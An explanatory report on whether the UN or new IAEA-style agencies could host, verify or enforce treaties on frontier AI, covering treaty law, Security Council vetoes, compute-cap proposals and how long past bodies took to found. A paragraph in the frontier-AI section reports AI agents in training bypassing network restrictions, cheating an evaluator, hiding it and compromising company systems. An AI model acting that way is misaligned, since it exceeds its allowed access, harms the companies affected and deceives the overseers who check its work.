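# Could intergovernmental bodies host or enforce international agreements on advanced AI?

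## What does it mean to host or enforce an international agreement?

An intergovernmental body is an organisation that states create, usually by treaty, and whose members are governments. The best known is the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states. Another is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States set up such bodies to do the work that an agreement among many governments requires. Someone has to call the meetings, keep the text and gather the reports. If the agreement is to have any force, someone also has to find out who is breaking it and respond. Many proposals for international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give some or all of this work to an existing or new intergovernmental body.

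Hosting an agreement means providing it with meetings, records and a permanent staff, or secretariat. Verifying it means checking, through declarations, inspection or measurement, whether the parties are keeping their commitments. Enforcing it means penalizing a party that breaks its commitments, or forcing that party to comply. People who call for an international AI body sometimes have different jobs in mind. Nabil points out in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted something like CERN, the shared European particle-physics laboratory, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted something like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

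### Treaties bind states

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Ratification is an act by which a state consents to be bound, and a state is a party if it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. A party must perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26) and may not use its own domestic law to excuse a failure to do so (Article 27), according to Trans-Lex's online copy of the same text, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969).

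A state that does not join a treaty generally has no obligations under it. The legal commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* bases this rule on the sovereignty and independence of states, and summarizes it with an old maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. A treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, but that normally takes years of consistent practice, which a new AI treaty would not have. A government that dislikes such a treaty can therefore avoid its obligations by not joining.

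Companies are not states, so they cannot become parties to a treaty of this kind. It reaches them only through the government that has authority over them. For example, a treaty on AI training would affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American companies, if the United States ratified it and then used its own laws or licences to make them comply. If the United States ratified the treaty but did nothing to implement it, the country would be in breach, not the companies. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that the power to slow AI down belongs to a small number of firms and the governments of the countries where they are based.

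### From convening to force

A body can perform eight functions for an agreement, listed from easiest to hardest, with one real body as an example of each.

| Function | Example | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | UN General Assembly | Brings all member states together to discuss a problem |
| Keep a secretariat | UN Secretariat | Staffs meetings; registers and publishes members' treaties |
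| Set standards | International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Agrees technical standards for communications networks |
| Collect declarations | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Receives states' accounts of their chemical weapons and relevant factories |
| Inspect | IAEA | Sends inspectors to compare nuclear material with a state's own accounts |
| Judge a breach | International Court of Justice | Rules on disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction |
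| Impose a penalty | UN Security Council | Orders sanctions, which member states must apply |
| Use force | UN Security Council | Authorises military action, which member states carry out |

How hard it is to host or enforce an agreement depends mostly on what states have to give up. To join a meeting, a state only has to send a delegation. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker, and none of them had to accept any obligations to attend. Governments can even do some of this work without a permanent body. The states at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain commissioned a series of scientific reports on AI. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser for the latest one, *International AI Safety Report 2026*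 (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026).

Declarations require more of a state, though it still chooses what to write down. Inspections let foreigners come and check. Many bodies work at or below the level of inspection, and few go beyond it. The International Court of Justice goes further because it can rule that a state has broken its obligations, but it cannot itself make the state comply. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, the winning state may take an ignored judgment to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". The World Trade Organization can permit a wronged member to retaliate with tariffs, but the member has to impose them itself.

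Another difficulty with penalties is that they also hurt the states that impose them. Cutting off trade with a country costs its trading partners money, so Article 50 of the Charter gives any state with special economic problems from such measures a right to consult the Council about them.

A body can perform one of the eight functions without performing the earlier ones. The Court, for example, judges without inspecting anything. The Security Council can order sanctions even when nobody has broken a treaty, because the legal trigger is a threat to peace. It could therefore, in principle, act on an AI danger without any AI agreement in place. A treaty breach does not necessarily threaten peace, so a proven violation of an AI agreement would not oblige the Council to act.

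### How the United Nations works

In the UN General Assembly, every member state has one vote. The Assembly may discuss and make recommendations on almost any subject (Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter), but its policy recommendations do not bind governments. Its strongest power over members is financial. It approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among members, and a member that owes at least two full years of contributions loses its Assembly vote unless the Assembly decides that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

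The Assembly can also create new bodies by resolution, without a treaty or ratification. In August 2025 it established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Bodies created this way can be set up quickly but have weak powers. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the Panel's reports as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and explains that the secretariat supports the scientific work without directing it. The Assembly could not have given the Panel a right to enter a company's data centre, because the Assembly does not have that right itself.

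The Security Council can make binding decisions on peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects ten others for two-year terms. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations or communications (Article 41), or take military action if it considers those measures inadequate (Article 42). All UN members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions (Article 25), which gives the Council the closest thing in international law to a power to command states that have not consented to the particular command. Members' duty to comply prevails over their obligations under other treaties (Article 103).

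A substantive decision by the UN Security Council needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but a vote against is a veto. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully under Chapter VI, but Article 27 does not require this for decisions under Chapter VII, such as sanctions. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself. This matters for AI because the United States and China, the two dominant countries in AI development, are both permanent members. The other members cannot remove the veto by amending the Charter, because an amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it (Article 108).

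The Secretariat, led by the Secretary-General, is the UN's civil service. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. The Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention (Article 99) but cannot order a state to do anything. He has no army and no power to tax, so he relies on what member states pay.

The Security Council has no army, but the drafters of the UN Charter intended it to have troops at its call, which member states would provide through agreements under Article 43. According to *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin, 2024), disagreement among the permanent members stalled this plan, and no state ever concluded an agreement. The Military Staff Committee, which the drafters created to help the Council command those forces, still meets frequently but has never performed that role.

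The Council has instead relied on states that volunteer their forces. It authorised states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait after the 1990 invasion, as legalblog.ie's *UN & Use of Force* recounts. In 2011 it authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, which The Week's *Does the U.N. ever actually go to war?* counts among the few modern cases of diplomatic consensus. An expert panel on UN peace operations, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Time for a New United Nations Peacekeeping Organization*, said that "the United Nations does not wage war". Even for peacekeeping, headquarters can deploy soldiers only after a Council resolution and must then ask member states to provide them, according to UN Peacekeeping.

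The Assembly, the Council, the Secretariat and the Court are organs of the UN, and its Charter governs them. The ITU, the IAEA and the OPCW are separate organisations, each with its own founding treaty, members and budget. The ITU, founded in 1865, is eighty years older than the UN. It is now a specialised agency, the Charter's term for an independent organisation linked to the UN by a formal agreement. The Assembly may examine the administrative budgets of such agencies, but it can only make recommendations.

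No state has a veto on the IAEA's board, so the board can find a country in violation even if a permanent member of the Security Council objects. A new AI agency could have the same freedom if its founders wrote it into the treaty, but they would have to persuade each state to ratify that treaty, including the states where the AI companies are based. If the agency then asked the Security Council to punish a violator, any permanent member could still veto the punishment.

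### Frontier AI and the reasons for seeking agreements

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program and answer questions across many fields, and companies now also run them as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Building one takes enormous computing power, or compute. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026) reported that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading systems. The case for international rules became more concrete in the summer of 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* described how, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried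 to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Panel's first lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and it declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of human control is. Its argument for looking beyond one company or country is stronger for being narrower: AI failures can cross borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Two days after the Panel published, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international safeguards. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), these included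 common testing standards, verification and incident reporting. The United States opposed a global regulatory body at the same meeting.

### A test for each function

Whether an intergovernmental body could do this work is too broad a question to answer all at once. A fair test considers each function separately, looking at what such bodies have done, under what conditions, and whether those conditions hold for AI.

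The UN has backed a war. In 1950 the Security Council recommended that states help South Korea repel the North's invasion, and they did. According to legalblog.ie, this was possible only because the Soviet Union had withdrawn from the Council in protest over China's seat. The Council could recommend similar action against the United States or China over an AI programme only if the accused state stayed away from the vote or chose not to veto the measure.

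Inspection is less clear-cut. Nabil argued that an agency modelled on the IAEA would suit AI poorly. Nuclear energy depends on physical reactors and fissile material, and the handful of states that dominate the field broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful. AI depends more on data, algorithms and widely available knowledge, private firms do much of the work, and experts still dispute the long-term dangers. He is right about private firms, but his point about low barriers to entry fits AI in general better than frontier AI, where the compute is physical and sits largely in two countries. That concentration probably makes inspection easier, since there are fewer places to look, but it also means that two governments could together keep inspectors away from most of the compute.

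## What would the proposed AI agreements ask an international body to do?

Since most of the compute behind frontier AI is in two countries, researchers who design agreements usually start with the chips. Their proposals would cap the computing power a developer may use, have an international body monitor for violations, and set out a response to states that cheat. The proposals are fairly similar on the cap and the monitoring. They differ most on the response, which ranges from the loss of a trade certificate to a military strike on a data centre. Governments have so far asked for much less than these proposals would require.

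### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short statement at UN headquarters in New York, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
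- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

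Twenty-two leaders had signed the Call when it came out, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Russia had not signed either, so the signatories at publication included no government with a veto in the Security Council. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative and repeated its request to member states, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*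 (2026).

News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The Call's text is weaker than that comparison suggests. "Enable verification" could mean no more than helping states to check one another, without international inspectors, and the Call has no provision for judging or punishing a breach. The request to companies has a similar gap, because the Call is not binding and a test is mandatory only if a government requires it.

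Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said the European Union and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end their irresponsible conduct. This would probably be faster, but it would work only on companies within reach of European or American courts, and Chinese developers mostly answer to the Chinese government.

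A meeting in Paris ended on 9 November 2026 with the signing of a second declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the participants included leaders of eight countries, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways to shut the models off. Governments and companies agreed to work on a common evaluation framework, to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. This last promise goes little further than the September Call on the question of an institution.

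### What the agreements would limit

Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips perform. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

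Belfield concedes that it would be more direct to regulate a model by what it can do. However, developers often discover this only after they have trained the model, or even released it, whereas a compute threshold can apply before training begins. The September Call proposes an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, but by then the model would often already exist.

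The proposed thresholds vary widely, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a review of the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The lowest, half the compute used to train GPT-2, comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The highest, from the campaign group PauseAI, is also the level above which the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

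The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft appears on their book's website as If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it would prohibit every party from building one. Since nobody knows how much further progress that would take, the draft sets limits well short of it:

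- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is banned. This is a twentieth of what GPT-4 used.
- Further training of an existing model is banned above 10²³ FLOP. Any model that predates the treaty counts as existing, so a company could not keep scaling up the training of its current ones.
- For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must notify the new agency beforehand, hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, but it can extend that period as often as it likes.
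- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

Two thirds of the agency's council could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Any fixed threshold becomes outdated, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agency could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that the threshold becomes outdated more slowly.

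Smaller models are harder to regulate. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that compute-based rules suit the companies that train the largest models but do little to control open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run, in some cases on a home computer. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, which no compute threshold would catch. This is a strong argument against relying on thresholds to prevent misuse of existing models. It is a weaker argument against using them to limit development of the next, larger model, which is the main purpose of most of these proposals. Gomes still wants a body similar to the IAEA, with safeguards built into the chips.

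### What the body would have to do

Researchers were already proposing dedicated institutions in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) explored four: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards, and two joint projects, one to develop advanced AI and one to research its safety. Only the standards organisation might also have monitored compliance. Miotti's treaty left its enforcement agency to later negotiations.

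The same year, Trager and colleagues proposed that an agency should certify states instead of companies. According to Scholefield and colleagues, an International Artificial Intelligence Organization would check whether each state complied with international standards. Governments would then license and police their own companies. This fits the way treaties work, and the agency would have less to do than if it inspected every developer. But the certificate would cover only a state's regulation, and a company can still deceive a good regulator.

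Belfield extends this idea with two institutions. His International AI Agency, the "IAEA for AI", would harmonise national rules, monitor whether states follow them, promote research and share the benefits. It would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The institutes would start with evaluations and agreed safeguards, and end with trial inspections of data centres. His Secure Chips Agreement draws on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import such chips.

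In a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Robinson also calls for a UN-backed International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. He would start with an agreement between the United States and China on AI in nuclear systems, possibly by 2028, and the agency would presumably come later. He argues that AI governance is now a patchwork of overlapping initiatives and that, without coordination, companies set their own standards.

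The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend relies much less on a central agency. National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and test models above it during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much compute their customers use. An international institution might carry out inspections, because states would trust it more than they trust each other, but the treaty would not depend on one. The main objection is that the institutes would often judge companies from their own country. China, for example, would have to trust an American institute's judgment of OpenAI's models. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction, so other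 states would have to accept its results.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "compute pause button" that would put much of the control into the hardware. Chips would have built-in limits, such as a cap on total calculations or a licence that expires. A global registry would track chips and components from factory to user, and sellers would have to know who their customers were. Governments would add export controls and production quotas. The aim is to make a forbidden training run technically infeasible as well as illegal, so that enforcement relies less on punishing people afterwards.

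MIRI's draft gives a central body the most to do. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a 15-member Executive Council and a technical secretariat. The parties would fund the agency through assessed contributions based on the UN's scale. Any linked set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility open to the agency's inspectors. States would have 120 days to find and move these chips, and would then update a register of them every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, so that the agency could watch the move.

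Agency staff would also monitor chip factories, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In data centres, staff could use cameras and power measurements to see what the chips were doing, or rerun a declared job at an agency facility to check that the operator had described it truthfully. How well these checks would work is a technical question, but the draft would require the state to switch off any chips whose use staff could not verify.

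The draft's research controls go further than those in the other proposals. The agency would classify work on better training methods, more efficient chips and AI beyond machine learning as either controlled or banned. States could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research. The agency could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and track the homes and employers of people who used to do such work. This would severely restrict scientists whose work was legal when they did it, and its legality in the United States is uncertain. The draft's notes cite a 1979 case over a magazine that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. The case might have tested whether the government can treat such knowledge as secret from the moment it is created, but the government dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule.

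The Executive Council could order a challenge inspection of a state suspected of cheating, and that state would have to open the site within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat on the Executive Council, but no veto. A majority could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over that government's objection. But the inspectors would need the inspected state's approval, and the state would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the Executive Council raised the limit.

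### Who would punish a violator

Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another of cheating first asks it to explain. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give a substantive reply within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can decide whether there was a violation. It can then require more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". The agency has no troops and cannot impose sanctions itself, so if the state refuses to comply, other states have to act.

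Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party could take them against a member or non-member if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents these operations as narrow and targeted, for cases where other methods are ineffective. Except in an emergency, a state would first have to try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The state would not need the agency's permission to act, but it would publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. The other parties would agree in advance not to retaliate.

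This is the most contestable part of the draft. It rests on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. The draft's justification is that superintelligence could arrive so fast, and do so much damage, that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive. States that join can agree not to treat a strike as aggression, but the treaty could not remove the Charter's protection from a state that stays out. A small country might well give up a secret data centre under threat of attack, but a strike on the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers.

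Belfield would penalize countries without certified regulation by cutting off their supply of chips. The states where the chip companies are based would enforce this by refusing exports. He notes that many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three companies worldwide, while the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Refusing exports could put real pressure on an importer, but it would do little to discipline the exporting countries, which would have to withhold chips from their own companies. Export restrictions are also imperfect. Gomes points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite severe restrictions, and that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

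Trager and colleagues would restrict trade in AI products rather than chips. To keep its own certificate, a state would have to limit such trade with uncertified states. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms, which gives this approach some support. They add that if the leading AI states, such as the United States and China, took part, other countries would have a powerful incentive to sign. By the same reasoning, if both stayed out, few countries would want to cut themselves off from American and Chinese AI to keep a certificate.

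The abstract of Scholefield and colleagues' paper gives the network of safety institutes "authority to pause development", but in the detailed recommendations the institutes decide that a model is too dangerous and the state then has to make the company stop. They set no penalty for a state that fails to do so. In the pause-button plan, hardware limits would prevent most violations, and regulators would fine data centres or seize chips when those limits failed. If Robinson's agency followed the IAEA closely, it would report violations to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

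The table groups the eight functions from the previous section into five columns. It assumes that Robinson's agency would work as the IAEA does.

| Proposal | Convene and staff | Set standards | Collect declarations and inspect | Judge a breach | Penalise or use force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | New organisation | Certifies states against shared standards | Checks states, not companies | Refuses a certificate | Certified states restrict trade |
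| Belfield | New agency, grown from safety institutes | Agrees safeguards | Monitors states; later inspects data centres | Refuses a certificate | Exporting states withhold chips |
| Robinson | New UN-backed agency | Yes | Yes | Agency's board | Security Council |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Network of national institutes | Institutes set the threshold | National bodies, perhaps an international one | Institutes judge the model | Each state stops its own companies |
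| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Multilateral bodies, with governments and companies | Expert panel revises the threshold | Chip registry and audits | Regulators | Hardware blocks use; regulators fine or seize |
| MIRI draft, If Anyone Builds It | New agency | Agency adjusts limits | Constant monitoring and challenge inspections | Executive Council, by majority | Council orders or recommends; states apply sanctions or force |
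| September 2026 Call | Institution convenes states | Yes | "Enable verification" | No provision | No provision |

In the last column, almost all of the work falls to states or the Security Council. The MIRI agency could order a training run to halt, but even it would rely on governments to make a defiant state obey. The only exception is hardware that enforces the limit by itself, and governments would still need to make manufacturers install it.

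### How feasible the designers think this is

None of the designers claims that governments are ready to sign. MIRI's drafters write that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses. A paper by MIRI's researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), builds the plan around a coalition led by the United States and China. In the version published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that the agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if states adopted it today, but that the political will does not exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective if states delay.

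Scholefield and colleagues likewise consider American and Chinese membership necessary. They want incident reporting to start early because they expect that the public and policymakers may have to see concrete harm before accepting a treaty. Their treaty would also base decisions about models partly on tests that are still immature. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume political will either, and they acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready for use. States might also have to retrofit or phase out chips already in circulation.

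Robinson is more hopeful, pointing out that Washington and Moscow cooperated on fusion energy during the Cold War and that necessity has brought rivals together before. The IAEA's history, as described in the notes to the MIRI draft, supports his case. States founded the agency in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT took effect and gave it much of its present inspection work. An AI agency could similarly begin with modest duties and take on inspections once a treaty existed. Nabil objects to any copy of the IAEA on the grounds that states disagree about AI's dangers more than they did about the spread of nuclear weapons, and that objection applies here too.

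Belfield starts with allies and expects the institutions to take years or decades. He argues that governments had already taken the first steps, including an American executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Belfield also says his scenarios would be much less compelling if frontier training no longer needed huge concentrations of chips, for example because developers learned to spread a run across many sites.

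His timetable is hard to reconcile with the fears behind the stricter proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that is roughly right, an agency that takes decades to build would come too late, and so would most treaties. Scholefield and colleagues therefore list separately the measures that governments could introduce at home without waiting for an agreement, such as security audits of AI developers and rules requiring cloud providers to identify their customers and report on their use of compute.

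## What has it taken to set up and host such bodies?

Intergovernmental bodies usually take years to set up, and most of that time is spent getting rival governments to agree. Hiring staff and finding a building takes less time. The IAEA, the model for many AI proposals, was one of the fastest to be set up.

### From first proposal to working organisation

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. A working group of 12 nations unanimously approved a *Revised Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) in April 1956, and 81 nations adopted the final text that October, according to IAEA's *History*. The agency formally came into existence on 29 July 1957, about three years and eight months after Eisenhower's speech, and 26 countries had ratified the statute by then, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th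 anniversary* (2017).

Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, points out that the idea of international control of atomic energy was more than ten years old when the agency was founded, and that the first attempts, from 1946 to 1948, came to nothing. The second attempt worked because, as Bechhoefer (1959) puts it in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the United States and the Soviet Union reached "a measure of agreement". It also required much less of them. Under the Statute, safeguards applied only to projects that the agency assisted, or where the states concerned requested them, so neither superpower had to open its weapons programme to inspection.

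The chemical weapons inspectorate took far longer to set up. Diplomats in Geneva began discussing a ban in 1968 and did not finish the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1992. For much of that time the Soviet Union refused to accept intrusive inspections. It changed its position in 1987, but the negotiators needed about five more years. States began signing in January 1993, and the treaty took effect in April 1997, establishing its inspectorate, the OPCW.

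A ban on nuclear test explosions has the worst record. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954. States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, but it is still not in force thirty years after they began signing it in September 1996.

The table adds two joint scientific projects: CERN, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France.

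| Body or treaty | First proposal or talks | Signing began | In force | Time from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | September 1954 | 4 years 9 months |
| ITER | November 1985 | November 2006 | October 2007 | 22 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 29 years |
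| Test-ban treaty | 1954 | September 1996 | Never | Not reached |

### How many states have to ratify

A treaty takes effect when the conditions in its text are met. The IAEA's Statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. This guaranteed that some countries with nuclear expertise would be members from the start, without letting any one of them delay the agency by staying out.

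The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, before either the United States or Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles, had ratified. The US Senate gave its consent only days before the treaty took effect. One reason it consented was that the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American chemical companies stood to lose business. The low threshold therefore put pressure on the holdouts, because the treaty was going ahead without them.

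The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Some of the nuclear powers wanted to make sure the treaty would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to being listed and refused to sign. North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nine of the 44 ratifications are therefore missing, and the treaty is not in force.

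Deciding which countries must ratify a treaty before it takes effect is harder for AI than it was for chemical weapons. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. If an AI treaty required both countries to ratify, either could keep it from taking effect, but without that requirement it could take effect while covering only a tenth of that computing power. A formula like the IAEA's, which required ratification by any three of five listed countries, doesn't help much when one of them has three quarters of what the treaty is meant to control. Restrictions on trade with outsiders might still draw in a holdout, as they did in 1997, but an AI treaty's members would be threatening to cut themselves off from the main suppliers.

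### The pace of AI and the quicker routes

In the same report, the Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that rate held for as long as it took to found the IAEA, AI systems would be able to complete such tasks that were about 75 to 2,000 times as long. If drafters set a treaty's limits at the start of that period, the treaty would probably be out of date before it took effect.

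This figure measures only one kind of task, and nobody knows how long the trend will last. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the Panel warns against developers assessing their own systems but relies on evidence from developers and people close to them, including this doubling time. But the comparison doesn't depend on the exact rate. If the doubling took 14 months, twice as long as the slower estimate, the tasks would still become more than eight times as long.

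Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that useful work can begin before ratification, and two earlier treaties offer good evidence for this. Signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention set up a preparatory commission in The Hague in 1993. It recruited and trained inspectors, so inspections began within weeks of the treaty taking effect. The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission has been building a worldwide network of stations since 1996 to detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. More than 300 of the 337 planned facilities are finished, and governments receive the data every day, even though the treaty is not in force.

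However, the commission has no right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event until the treaty takes effect. Its stations can do most of their work from outside the country they are monitoring, because an underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a training run gives off no comparable signal. An interim AI secretariat could write standards, collect voluntary reports and train inspectors, but it would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments to enter a data centre.

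States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before ratification. For example, governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in October 1947, began applying it provisionally in January 1948, and continued until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But states can apply a treaty provisionally only as quickly as domestic law allows. These governments could cut tariffs at once because they already had the legal power to do so, and few governments have a similar power to stop a company from training an AI model.

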